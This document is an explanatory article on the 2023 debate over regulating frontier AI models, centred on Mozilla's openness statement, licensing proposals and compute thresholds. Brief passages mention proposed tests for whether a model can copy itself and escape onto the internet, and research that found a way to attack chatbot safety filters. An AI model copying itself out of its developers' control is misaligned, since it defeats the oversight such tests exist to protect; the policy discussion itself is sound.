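# The Mozilla statement and the AI Alliance: the 2023 coalitions for open AI models

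## What rules for the most capable AI models were proposed in 2023?

Two coalitions defended open AI models in the autumn of 2023. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, led the Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness and published it on 31 October. IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and research bodies, on 5 December. Governments were then considering special duties for developers of the most capable models, and some proposals would have made it hard to publish such models for anyone to download. The coalitions named no bill in their 2023 texts, so their supporters' concerns have to be inferred from the proposals circulating at the time.

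### Open and closed models

A model like the one behind ChatGPT consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which the developer's computers adjust gradually during training. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model and alter it. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many uses. A frontier model is a foundation model that is among the most capable of its time.

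The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights, while the developer of a closed model keeps them and lets others use the model through a service. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) also counts a model as open if its weights are widely available, even if the training data and code are private and the licence forbids some uses.

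Once people have downloaded a model's weights, they can run the model without the developer's servers and share copies even if the developer objects. The developer can close its own download page but cannot recall copies already downloaded.

### Rules for models and rules for uses

If one company trains a large language model and another uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants, use-level regulation applies to the hiring tool. The tool's maker, or the employer who buys it, might have to test it for bias and tell applicants that a machine is ranking them. The company that trained the model has no extra duties, and neither does someone who uses the same model to write poems.

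Frontier-model regulation applies to the company that trains the model, before anyone uses it to build a product such as a hiring tool. The regulation is meant to address what the model could do in anyone's hands, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The strictest version is licensing, which requires the developer to get the government's permission before training or releasing the model.

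IBM, which later co-founded the AI Alliance, argued at a US Senate hearing in May 2023 for rules on specific uses of AI. Its chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, asked Congress to avoid "regulating the technology itself" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*) and thought existing agencies could handle most of the regulation. When Senator Lindsey Graham pressed Montgomery on whether makers of AI tools should need a licence, Montgomery said "potentially, yes" for some of them. Senator Mazie Hirono pointed out that the same general-purpose tool can write a joke or produce material for election fraud, and it is not clear how a regulator who looks only at uses would tell these apart in advance.

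### Altman's licensing agency, May 2023

On 16 May, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. He suggested that the government consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capability. When Senator John Kennedy asked for specifics, Altman described a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass set tests before deployment, for instance on whether they can copy themselves and escape onto the internet, and independent experts would audit the results.

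Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that the amount of computation used in training would be the easiest licensing threshold to set, though it would have to change as algorithms improved. Altman preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as changing a person's beliefs or behaviour or helping to create novel biological agents. He wanted the law to leave start-ups, individual researchers and "our open source community" alone below the threshold. He told Hirono that the licence was meant for the much more powerful systems to come and was unnecessary for the models of 2023.

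The proposal therefore exempted open developers only while their models stayed below the threshold. Above it, they would have needed a licence like anyone else. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who testified alongside Altman, went further. He wanted a safety review before wide deployment, modelled on the approval of medicines, and an agency with the authority "to call things back". No agency could recall an open-weight model after its release.

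Many leaders of the top laboratories shared the worry behind these proposals. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Signing did not commit anyone to licensing or to closed models, and Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI published its image models openly, also signed. Altman's own position later changed. By May 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, he was asking Congress for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

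### *Frontier AI Regulation*, July 2023

In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) supplied the reasoning and much of the detail for the agency that Altman had sketched in a few sentences. Its 24 contributors came from universities, think tanks and companies, and three of the six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Critics who suspected the large laboratories of wanting to shut out rivals noticed these affiliations.

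The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" covers foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale. It gives three reasons why rules for particular sectors would miss part of the danger. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, during training or after release. Developers cannot reliably stop users from getting round safeguards. Models also spread, through open release, imitation or theft, to criminals and hostile states that no sector regulator supervises. The paper's examples of spread include LLaMA, a language model that Meta offered to approved researchers in February 2023. Within about a week, users had posted the weights on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms.

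Anderljung and colleagues then set out three building blocks for a regulatory regime:

- a process for setting safety standards, with experts from outside the industry taking part;
- registration and reporting duties, so that regulators can see what developers are building;
- means of making developers comply, which could run from voluntary certification through fines to licensing.

Anderljung and colleagues discuss two kinds of licence. A deployment licence would work like drug approval. The developer would have to show that the model meets the standards before releasing it widely. A development licence would be needed before a training run starts and could require, for example, good security against theft of the weights. They are more hesitant about both than later summaries tend to suggest. They hold that licensing is warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches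 look inadequate, and that imposing it on the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They also warn that regulation can strengthen incumbents and say that governments should design rules to avoid this.

Anderljung and colleagues call open-sourcing potentially "an important public good" and credit it with cheaper access and better academic scrutiny, but they make an exception for frontier models. They think it may be prudent to hold back open release of dangerous capabilities "until safe deployment is demonstrably feasible", much as security researchers withhold the details of a software flaw until the company has had time to fix it. If tests found no severe risk in a model but left notable uncertainty, sharing its weights with high-risk parties might still be limited during a monitoring period of perhaps twelve months.

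In a list of practices for after release, Anderljung and colleagues say developers should have the legal and technical ability to "roll back" a deployed model at short notice. Their example of how to keep that ability matters most for open developers, because it involves not open-sourcing the model until doing so appears safe enough.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023

Two senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, brought licensing closer to legislation. They led the subcommittee that had heard Altman, and they had already taken an interest in open weights, writing to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 6 June about the LLaMA leak. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Senator Hawley's office, 2023) quotes their complaint that the model was now available to anyone "without monitoring or oversight". MediaPost's *Senators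 Question Meta Over 'Unrestrained' AI Release* quotes a blunter claim from the letter, that open models, once released, "will always be available to bad actors". Experts who spoke to VentureBeat saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI.

The senators' framework is dated 7 September 2023. They announced it the next day, and Blumenthal hoped for a detailed proposal by the end of the year (Inside Privacy, 2023). Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)", or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, they would need programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit licence applicants. Separate provisions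 would let people sue over harms and get a human review when a company used AI to make a consequential decision about them.

The framework therefore mixed the two kinds of rule. It would have required a licence for GPT-4 because of the kind of model it was, and for facial recognition models because of how people use them. The text does not mention open models, and it omits Altman's exemption for small and open developers. Meta or Mozilla could not have told from it whether a free model somewhat weaker than GPT-4 would need a licence. The principles were not binding, and Congress did not enact them. But in the autumn of 2023 the framework was the most concrete licensing plan with senior backing in both parties. Blumenthal put licence requirements first in a list of common-sense principles, in a statement his office carried in *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review* (2023).

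### *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, September 2023

At the end of the same month, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) published *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, the first of these proposals to focus mainly on open release. A preprint copy followed in November. The paper shared three contributors with the July paper, and its lead author worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, as Anderljung did. Seger and colleagues accept that open-sourcing has done far more good than harm for most software and for AI so far, but they argue that "some highly capable models will be too risky to open-source ...". In a footnote, they add that they do not regard existing models as too risky and make no prediction about the next generation.

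Much of the argument rests on the fact that an open release can't be undone. If a flaw or a dangerous ability is discovered later, users can keep running the original version, and those who mean harm have good reason to refuse the update. Seger and colleagues therefore call for a more thorough risk assessment before an open release than before a closed one, with testers who can retrain the model as an attacker would. If the risks outweigh the benefits, they say, the developer should consider releasing the model in stages or giving vetted researchers and auditors controlled access.

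They doubt that developers will do this voluntarily, and they list ways governments could compel it, including liability law, mandatory assessments, licensing and fines. They consider liability lighter and more flexible, but because it applies only after harm has occurred, they see regulation as the only way to enforce compliance before the weights are released. They don't recommend a particular mix of these measures. They also concede the point open developers were making most loudly, that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain a competitive advantage.

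### Why the same rule weighs more on an open developer

Only the proposal by Seger and colleagues was aimed mainly at open models. The other plans would have applied to both open and closed developers, but the same duties would not have burdened them equally, even if their models were equally capable and differed only in that one company sold access through a website and the other was about to publish its weights.

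The first proposed rule was testing before release. A closed developer can test the product as customers will use it, with its filters, usage rules and ability to ban users in place. An open developer has to assume that somebody will remove the filters, and must also assess what the model could do after outsiders fine-tune it, meaning train it further on new data. This makes the testing more extensive and the result less certain. The difference is smaller when a closed developer sells fine-tuning as a service because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, customers can then weaken a closed model's safeguards too.

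If developers need a licence to release a model, uncertainty about how others will modify it becomes a barrier to open release. A regulator who licenses a closed model by mistake can take it off the market by withdrawing the licence. Withdrawing an open model's licence stops only the official downloads. A sensible regulator will therefore want more proof of safety from an open developer before granting a licence, and may not get it, because nobody can show that every future modification will be harmless.

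Duties that apply after release are even harder for open developers to meet. A closed developer can look for incidents in its records of user requests, but an open developer by default cannot see how people use its model. Kapoor and colleagues note that an open developer might arrange some monitoring with the companies that host its model, but this would not cover copies on private machines.

A closed developer can meet a duty to be able to shut its model down because the model runs on its own servers. An open developer loses this ability once it publishes the model, so a duty that covered every copy would in effect ban publishing any model within its scope, even if the law never mentioned open release. Legislators can avoid this by limiting the duty to copies under the developer's control, but the duty would then not cover downloaded copies.

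The heavier burden on open developers does not show that the rules would be unfair. Anderljung and Seger and their colleagues would say the burden is heavier because open models are harder to control, which is the problem they set out to address. But the burden does explain how an open developer could support safety testing in general and still see a licensing bill as a threat to its way of working. Some duties, such as registering a large training run, would fall about equally on open and closed developers.

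### Which models would a compute threshold have caught?

The threshold would determine which models the rules covered. Altman had called training computation the easiest measure. Anderljung and colleagues also suggested it as a first filter, citing an estimate that 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps) would exceed any training run up to then.

A rule of thumb gives the computation behind a language model:

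training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are roughly the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about 4 more.

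Llama 2 70B, the largest open-weight language model that Meta released in July 2023, has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

The EU later chose a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, about 12 times the compute used to train Meta's model. The US executive order of October 2023 used 10^26 FLOP, about 119 times the model's training compute. To reach even the EU threshold with a model of the same size, Meta would have needed about 24 trillion tokens of text.

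By this measure, the rules under discussion would not have applied to Meta's best open model of 2023. This fits the insistence of both groups of researchers that they were concerned about later models. But in July 2024 Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The same calculation gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for that model, above the lower threshold and below the higher one. Compute is also a rough measure of danger, as Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge, because better data and algorithms can produce the same ability with less compute. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework set no numerical threshold.

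### October to December 2023

The two coalitions appeared as governments were starting to decide on rules for the most capable AI models. On 30 October, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, told the Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of models with widely available weights. Mozilla published its statement the next day. On 1 and 2 November, the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where ministers and company heads discussed the risks of frontier models. In Brussels, negotiators spent November arguing over what the EU's AI Act should require of foundation models. IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance on 5 December. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* dates the EU negotiators' political agreement on the Act to 8 December.

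## What does the Mozilla statement argue?

Mozilla's statement, published on 31 October 2023, is only about 360 words long. Its signatories argue that openness makes AI safer and that hasty regulation could leave too much power with too few companies. The argument is easy to agree with but hard to test, because they don't explain what it should mean for a particular law or model.

### How the statement came about

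Camille François of Columbia University and Mark Surman, president of the Mozilla Foundation, are the first two signatories of Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. Columbia's Institute of Global Politics describes it as an open letter that Mozilla and Columbia coordinated. A timeline that Mozilla (2024) published in January dates the release to October 2023, before the Bletchley Park summit. The timeline links to a Politico newsletter of 31 October and a report in the Evening Standard. On 7 November, Surman and François published a joint blog post, Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023), to explain what they had meant by the statement. More than 1,500 people had signed the statement by then, and the total later reached 1,821.

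Mozilla took part in the summit but co-signed a letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, about the lack of civil society groups there. Surman and François complained that the week's news had made AI look like a choice between "unbridled optimism, or existential fear".

People at the summit were already arguing about open release. A Politico newsletter of 3 November, reproduced by the British open-technology organisation OpenUK (2023), described two camps. OpenAI and Anthropic leaned towards closed models, while Meta, Stability AI and the research group EleutherAI were developing open ones. The computer scientist Wendy Hall told Politico that the roundtables she attended had reached "no real consensus". The British government's summary of the discussions included a suggestion to discuss open and closed release "but not too heatedly". The newsletter did not mention Mozilla's statement.

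### The text, claim by claim

The signatories begin by calling for openness, transparency and broad access to reduce "current and future harms" from AI. They want this to be "a global priority", a phrase the Center for AI Safety had used in May in its one-sentence statement about extinction. That statement also referred to "societal-scale risks", and Mozilla's signatories write of "society-scale harm". They may well be echoing it deliberately, but they do not mention extinction.

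The Mozilla statement concedes that malicious actors can abuse openly available models and that "ill-equipped developers" can deploy them, but it replies that the same is true of proprietary technologies. It adds that experience has shown that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous". It calls the idea that tight proprietary control is the only way to protect people from society-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

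The Mozilla statement argues that history shows rushing towards "the wrong kind" of regulation can concentrate power and so hurt competition and innovation. It adds that open models can inform the debate and improve policymaking, and it calls openness and transparency "essential ingredients" for safety, security and accountability.

The signatories also admit that people are still debating what "open" means for AI, though they want the debate to encourage experiments and not to delay them. They ask for investment in a range of approaches, "from open source to open science", with three aims:

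- a better understanding of AI's capabilities, risks and harms, through independent research and shared knowledge;
- more public scrutiny and accountability, by helping regulators adopt tools to monitor large AI systems;
- lower barriers to entry for new developers who want to build responsible AI.

The Mozilla statement calls for investment in helping regulators monitor AI, which suggests that its signatories did not want governments to leave AI alone.

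The statement's closing line calls openness "an antidote, not a poison". Just before it, the signatories acknowledge that they differ on how developers should manage and release open-source AI.

The statement's signatories name no bill, propose no compute threshold and ask for no exemption. They do not distinguish the models of 2023 from more capable future ones, or discuss the fact that nobody can recall weights after release. Seger and colleagues had based their case for caution on those two points a month earlier. The omissions probably made the statement easier to sign, both for people who opposed every restriction on open weights and for people who wanted a licence for the most dangerous models.

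### Premises and conclusions

Put in order, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Open models carry risks of abuse and of careless deployment.
2. Proprietary technologies carry the same kinds of risk.
3. Public access and scrutiny make technology safer.
4. Rushing into the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power and hurt competition and innovation.
5. So tight proprietary control is not the only path to safety.
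6. So safety, security and accountability require openness and transparency.

The conclusion that safety requires openness claims much more than the conclusion that proprietary control is not the only path to safety. The signatories can establish the weaker conclusion by showing one other path that works. For the stronger one, they need to rule out every path without openness, and their premises don't do this. If scrutiny makes technology safer, it follows that openness helps, but not that it is essential.

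Even the claim about scrutiny is supported only by a general appeal to experience, with no example. Surman and François gave one a week later, writing that open source had already caught critical bugs in the software tools developers use to build AI. But success at finding bugs in a tool's source code doesn't guarantee success at the different task of finding a dangerous ability among billions of weights.

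These two conclusions would not determine what a government should do. A minister could accept both and still forbid a company to publish the weights of one especially dangerous model, while requiring the company to give outside researchers access.

The blog post also changes the tone of the letter's closing line, which called openness an antidote. Surman and François say the letter acknowledged that open source and open science are "neither a silver bullet nor a danger". This is a more modest claim about the benefits than the letter made, but a bolder one about the risks, since the signatories had begun by conceding that open models have them. Elsewhere in the post, though, Surman and François accept that bad actors could abuse open models, and they say that open source "isn't a panacea". They seem to see openness as a useful tool whose effects depend on how people use it. That position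 is sensible, but it doesn't provide a rule for any particular release.

### Who thought proprietary control was the "only path"?

The Mozilla statement rejects the idea that tight, proprietary control of foundational AI models is the only way to prevent society-scale harm. Hardly anyone who had published a proposal held that view. Altman, like Seger and colleagues, had wanted to restrict only the most capable open models. Anderljung and colleagues, like Altman, had wanted outside checks on closed models too.

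Dario Amodei of Anthropic may have come closest to claiming that only proprietary control could protect people. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, recalls Amodei telling Congress in 2023 that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path". That warning about where open models were heading still falls some way short of the claim.

The signatories therefore argued against a position that few of their opponents would have defended. Refuting it does little to weaken the narrower view that some future models will be too dangerous to publish.

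In their defence, they may have been thinking of what the proposals would do, whatever the proposers intended. A duty to be able to withdraw a model, for example, could in effect forbid open release. Surman and François make a similar point in their post, writing that some people "use the fear of existential risk" to propose approaches that would shut down open-source AI. One of their links goes to Fortune's coverage of Altman's Senate testimony. This claim is unfair to Altman, but it is much more reasonable as a prediction about the most capable models.

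### If closed models are risky too, are open ones any worse?

People can abuse closed models, but open models could still be riskier. Motorcyclists and bus passengers both have accidents, and that alone doesn't show which way of travelling is safer. A fair comparison would cover how often each kind of model leads to harm, how bad the harm is, and whether anyone could stop it once it had started.

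The signatories do not make this comparison, but Surman and François do so briefly when they write that internet history shows proprietary technologies to be "just as likely to be abused". They cite nothing in support, and the history of internet technology may be a poor guide to models with new abilities. The claim also addresses only the likelihood of abuse. If criminals abused an open model and a closed one equally often, the open model could still do more damage because its developer could not cut them off.

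A better form of the argument is about marginal risk, the risk that an open model adds to what closed models and existing tools already allow. Peter Cihon, a policy manager at the code-hosting company GitHub, asked about this at the AI Fringe, a set of events held alongside the summit, according to a newsletter that OpenUK reproduced. By March 2024 Mozilla was also urging policymakers to look at the marginal risks of open models. The dangers of closed models count here because they are part of the baseline. If a closed model already gives a fraudster some kind of help, an equally capable open model adds less risk. But someone has to make this comparison case by case, and it can't show in advance that no open model will ever add much risk.

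In July 2026, Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, addressed the problem that open model weights cannot be recalled once released. He argues that a company's power to revoke access comes from its contracts with customers, and that the people Amodei feared "were never customers". The US government also has little power over developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which publish the weights of models near the frontier.

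The point about foreign developers is strong when an equally capable open model already exists, since an American ban would then achieve little. It does not apply to the first model with a new and dangerous ability. The point about customers fits poorly with the 2023 statement. If malicious actors abuse proprietary technologies, as the signatories insist, then some of them are presumably customers, and a company that bans them does some good.

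Mozilla's later *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI* is more careful than the 2023 statement because it separates making AI applications safe from preventing malicious misuse. It argues that open source generally helps make applications safe, because companies compete to build safer products and more people can audit them. On malicious misuse, it says only that there is "vigorous debate" about whether and how wider access creates new risks. For example, a hospital that uses an open model benefits when outsiders find the model's mistakes, but their scrutiny does much less to stop a fraudster from using the same model.

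### Which kind of openness?

The signatories describe what they want in several ways, including "broad access", "openly available models", "public access and scrutiny" and "transparent approaches". A company could provide some of these without the others. For example, it could describe its training data and test results in detail while keeping the model closed. It could also let outside researchers examine the model without releasing the weights, or release the weights and disclose almost nothing about the data.

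Evidence for one of these policies may therefore not support another. Suppose a company lets independent researchers probe a closed model, publishes what they find and fixes the flaws. Outside scrutiny would have made the technology safer, as the signatories would predict, while the weights stayed private. This could advance two of the statement's aims, independent research and better tools for regulators. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) deals with the minimum conditions for public scrutiny when developers keep their models behind proprietary interfaces. Seger and colleagues had also suggested controlled access for researchers and auditors, so they could have agreed with much of the statement on this reading of openness.

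The signatories can fairly answer that they never hid the ambiguity. They write that the meaning of "open" is under debate and ask for a range of approaches, which would include research access to closed models. They could also say that anyone with published weights can test the model without asking permission, whereas a company decides who takes part in its access programme and can end it. That independence might be worth some extra risk, but the signatories would have to argue that it is, and the statement does not make that argument.

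In February 2024, Mozilla and Columbia brought together more than 40 scholars and practitioners to discuss what "open" should mean for AI. The paper that followed, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), surveys existing definitions and deliberately offers no definitive list of requirements. One difficulty is that definitions of open-source software "do not translate easily to AI systems".

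A second meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, dealt with safety. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) describes the resulting research agenda, which covers the tools that developers have or still need to deploy open models responsibly and includes a survey of filters for harmful content. The agenda is more practical than anything in the 2023 text. It is most useful to developers who want to be careful, since someone who runs an open model privately can leave the filters out.

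### Which regulation is the wrong kind?

The claim that the wrong kind of regulation does harm is true by definition, so it becomes informative only once someone names the rules in question. Surman and François did so a week later, when they criticised the summit for its "nods" towards licensing large language models. They quoted the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argued that licensing would "increase concentration and may worsen AI risks". In *AI Insight Forum*, a written submission to a group of US senators on 8 November, Surman (2023) warned that restrictive licensing would make a few companies gatekeepers.

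In the same submission to the senators, which Mozilla also published on its blog, Surman wrote that "binding rules should be a part of this course of action". Surman and François had also complained about the summit's focus on self-regulation by companies, which in their view "isn't really governance at all". They welcomed much of Biden's executive order and wanted governments to enforce competition law more firmly, noting that Google and Amazon had invested in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI. Earlier in the year, according to Mozilla's timeline, the organisation had co-written a policy brief urging the EU not to exclude generative AI from its AI Act. Mozilla therefore favoured regulation but opposed licensing in 2023, though its position is not evidence of the other signatories' views.

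The argument about power also lacks a step connecting power with safety. The signatories say that concentrated power hurts competition and innovation, but a market can have plenty of both and still produce dangerous products. Amanda Brock, chief executive of OpenUK, offered one such step at the AI Fringe. She argued that open models reduce the risk of systemic failure that comes from too many people depending on one company's model.

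In July 2026, Mozilla and a large group of companies signed an open letter that used the same reasoning. They warned that concentrating AI behind a few closed models creates "single points of failure", according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were among the first to sign. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, despite offering mostly closed models, but Anthropic did not.

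The companies made somewhat weaker claims than Mozilla's signatories had in 2023. They wrote that relying only on closed models is "not inherently safe" and that openness "may be one of the most important paths" to safety. Both are easier to defend than the claim that openness is essential.

### How critics responded

Published criticism that names the 2023 statement is hard to find. Most of the argument that autumn was about open release in general, or about regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. The statement contains no accusations of bad faith, but on the day Mozilla published it, Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reported that Yann LeCun, who signed it, had accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. LeCun feared a "catastrophe" in which "a small number of companies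 will control AI".

During the summit, Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* responded to the general charge of regulatory capture. It argued that not every safety rule amounts to capture, and that even some challengers to the big companies wanted government to step in. This doesn't answer the statement's milder claim, because a well-meant rule can also concentrate power.

Platformer summed up the opponents' case with an admittedly glib analogy, in which somebody invents the hammer and a government can either make every buyer get a licence or let anyone buy one and punish assault. Wendy Hall was less sympathetic, telling Politico that the arguments for open source were "a bit like saying anyone can have a gun". Both comparisons assume an answer to the disputed question of how dangerous the models are. But Hall shared the signatories' worry about power, saying that if governments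 banned open source, "all the power goes to the big companies".

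## Who signed the Mozilla statement, and where did they disagree?

Mozilla's page listed 1,821 signatures in December 2025, more than 1,500 of them from the statement's first week. The signatories wanted openness for different reasons, and some of the best known disagreed about whether governments should regulate AI models at all.

### The 82 names on the page

Mozilla's page shows 82 names above a link to the full list. Sorted by the affiliation that each person gave, they fall into these groups:

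| Group | Names | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | 18 | Arvind Narayanan (Princeton), Deborah Raji (UC Berkeley) |
| Other companies | 14 | Flower Labs, Fiddler AI, Truepic |
| Developers and distributors of open models | 12 | Mistral (3), Meta (2), Hugging Face (2), EleutherAI (2), LAION (2), Allen Institute for AI (1) |
| Mozilla | 8 | Mark Surman, Mitchell Baker |
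| Civil-liberties and AI-accountability groups | 6 | Electronic Frontier Foundation, Access Now, Algorithmic Justice League |
| Open-source and open-knowledge bodies | 6 | Linux Foundation, Wikimedia Foundation |
| Investors | 4 | Andrew Ng (AI Fund), Anjney Midha (Andreessen Horowitz) |
| Media | 4 | Maria Ressa (Rappler), Nabiha Syed (The Markup) |
| Think tanks and policy groups | 3 | Centre for European Policy Studies |
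| No affiliation given | 3 | Moez Draief |
| Serving officials | 2 | Jean-Noël Barrot (France), Audrey Tang (Taiwan) |
| Former officials | 2 | Nicole Wong, Felix Reda |

Twelve of the 82 signatories, about 15 per cent, came from the organisations with the most direct stake in open models, several of which are non-profits. Commercial developers, investors and other companies supplied 25 names, not counting Mozilla's, so business people were a large minority of the list. Seven signatories gave a French institution or office, including three at Mistral, the Paris company that had begun publishing its models' weights that autumn.

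A count by affiliation misses some connections. Yann LeCun appears under Meta but was also a professor at New York University. Mozilla's circle was also somewhat wider than the eight names suggest. Draief gave no affiliation, although Surman and Draief (2023) had jointly presented Mozilla's plans for open-source AI tools in March, in *Mozilla wants to do for A.I. what it did for web browsers*. Raffi Krikorian signed under the name Technically Optimistic and later became Mozilla's chief technology officer.

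The 82 are also not a fair sample of everyone who signed. They make up less than 5 per cent of the total, and many are prominent people whom a campaign would want at the top of its list. The other 1,739 signatories could have a quite different mix of jobs.

### Why they could sign the same text

The signatories describe their perspectives as "different, and sometimes divergent". Surman and Camille François wrote in their Mozilla blog post that the community forming around AI governance included people who usually disagree. People could have signed for at least four different reasons.

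Open models appealed to small companies as a way into the market. A start-up that cannot afford to train a large model needs one it can build on, preferably without depending on a competitor. Surman told senators that open source gives start-ups such building blocks and keeps dominant vendors from locking in their customers. Investors in start-ups share this interest indirectly. Meta and Mistral already had their own models and stood to gain from being free to publish them.

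Researchers who examine AI systems for faults instead wanted access that companies could not easily refuse, which their work requires. Raji and Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, are known for testing companies' face-analysis software for racial and gender bias. In his submission to the Senate, Surman added that open models help outsiders audit closed ones. He cited researchers who had used open-source AI to develop a method for testing the safety filters of language models, including those of popular proprietary chatbots, and had found a possible way to attack them. A critic could use the same example against him, since attackers can also practise on an open model.

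Civil-liberties groups had reason to worry about the government deciding who may publish what. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, signed the Mozilla statement in 2023. In March 2024 her organisation and Mozilla issued a joint letter on open models. Mozilla (2024) quoted the letter's call for the White House and Congress to "exercise great caution" over whether and how to regulate the models' publication, which leaves room for some restrictions.

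Some signatories, including Ng, also doubted that AI could cause human extinction. Blake Richards, of McGill University and the Quebec AI institute Mila, wrote an essay with Lajoie and Sridhar for the magazine Noema that questioned the focus on extinction. Narayanan and two colleagues had argued that more urgent harms deserve more weight if runaway AI would require a scientific advance nobody can foresee. Someone who thinks the worst outcome is very unlikely will see less reason to accept the drawbacks of restricting open models.

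These motives lead to different policies. A law requiring closed developers to give independent researchers access would give an auditor much of what she wants. But it would not help a start-up that needs to download weights, and an investor who dislikes regulation might oppose it.

### Surman's case for rules on models as well as uses

In his written submission of 8 November to the AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings that Senate leaders held on AI policy, Surman opposed restrictive licensing. He also said that small companies and open-source developers should not be exempt from oversight or binding rules. He saw a difference between requiring every project to meet minimum standards of responsible release and banning open source because of hypothetical harms.

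Surman used an example about liability to explain why rules on uses were not enough. Suppose a mental-health company fine-tunes a leading laboratory's model and offers it to patients as a chatbot, which then gives harmful advice. The fault could lie in the laboratory's training, the company's fine-tuning, or the decision to offer patients such a system at all. Surman concluded that lawmakers should be sceptical of regulating only the "application layer".

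Surman argued that some faults, such as prejudice or a tendency to make up facts, are present in the model before any customer sees it. A company that builds a chatbot on the model may be able to reduce them, but the original developer can usually do more. Other faults arise only in a particular setting, and he thought the company that deploys the model there should be responsible for them. He therefore wanted to spread liability along the whole chain, from data collection to deployment.

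Surman's argument is somewhat weaker for open models than for closed ones, because a company with the weights can retrain the model itself instead of depending on the developer to correct it. But many companies that download models lack the staff to find a hidden bias, let alone remove it, so the argument still partly applies.

Surman asked for a proportionate approach to open-source developers that considered their size and purpose, so that fear of lawsuits would not paralyse community projects. He wrote that a small non-profit research group is in a different position from a large technology company that releases open models as part of a wider business strategy. He also warned that many actors use "narratives of openness as a facade" to advance their own interests. He named no company, but his description of the large one fits Meta, and two of Meta's leading scientists had just signed the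 statement with him.

Much of the rest of the submission was about privacy. Surman wanted Congress to pass a federal privacy law and the Federal Trade Commission to write its own rules in the meantime. He asked what redress people should have when a developer has already trained a model on their data and cannot undo the training. Such a privacy law would bind those who train open or closed models, well before anyone builds an application.

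### LeCun and Ng on regulating uses

In 2021, two years before the statement, LeCun told the news agency AFP that he generally favoured "regulating a particular application rather than a technology", as The Star's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech* (2021) reported. He held the same view in 2023. In May, Fortune (2023) quoted him as being "all for regulating products that get in the hands of people" but seeing no point in regulating research and development. In October he called regulating AI research "incredibly counterproductive" in an interview with the Financial Times, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*.

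LeCun was more accommodating before the Senate Intelligence Committee on 19 September. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, LeCun (2023) said that his support for open source "doesn't mean that every model can or should be open sourced". He also welcomed work with regulators on transparency requirements, mitigations and standards for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Red-teaming can test a model before anyone has chosen a use for it, so he was not ruling out every standard for models. However, he was appearing as Meta's chief AI scientist, and he praised the voluntary commitments that Meta and other companies had made to the White House. The testimony does not specify which standards, if any, should be compulsory.

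Ng made the fullest case for regulating uses of AI in his December 2023 *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. He distinguished between a technology, which can serve many purposes, and an application, which serves a particular one. His example was the electric motor, which can drive a blender or a car. A regulator can list the dangers of blenders and cars but can say little about the dangers of motors in general. He therefore asked for rules on medical devices, loan decisions, self-driving cars and social media, and called regulating the technology itself "ill-advised".

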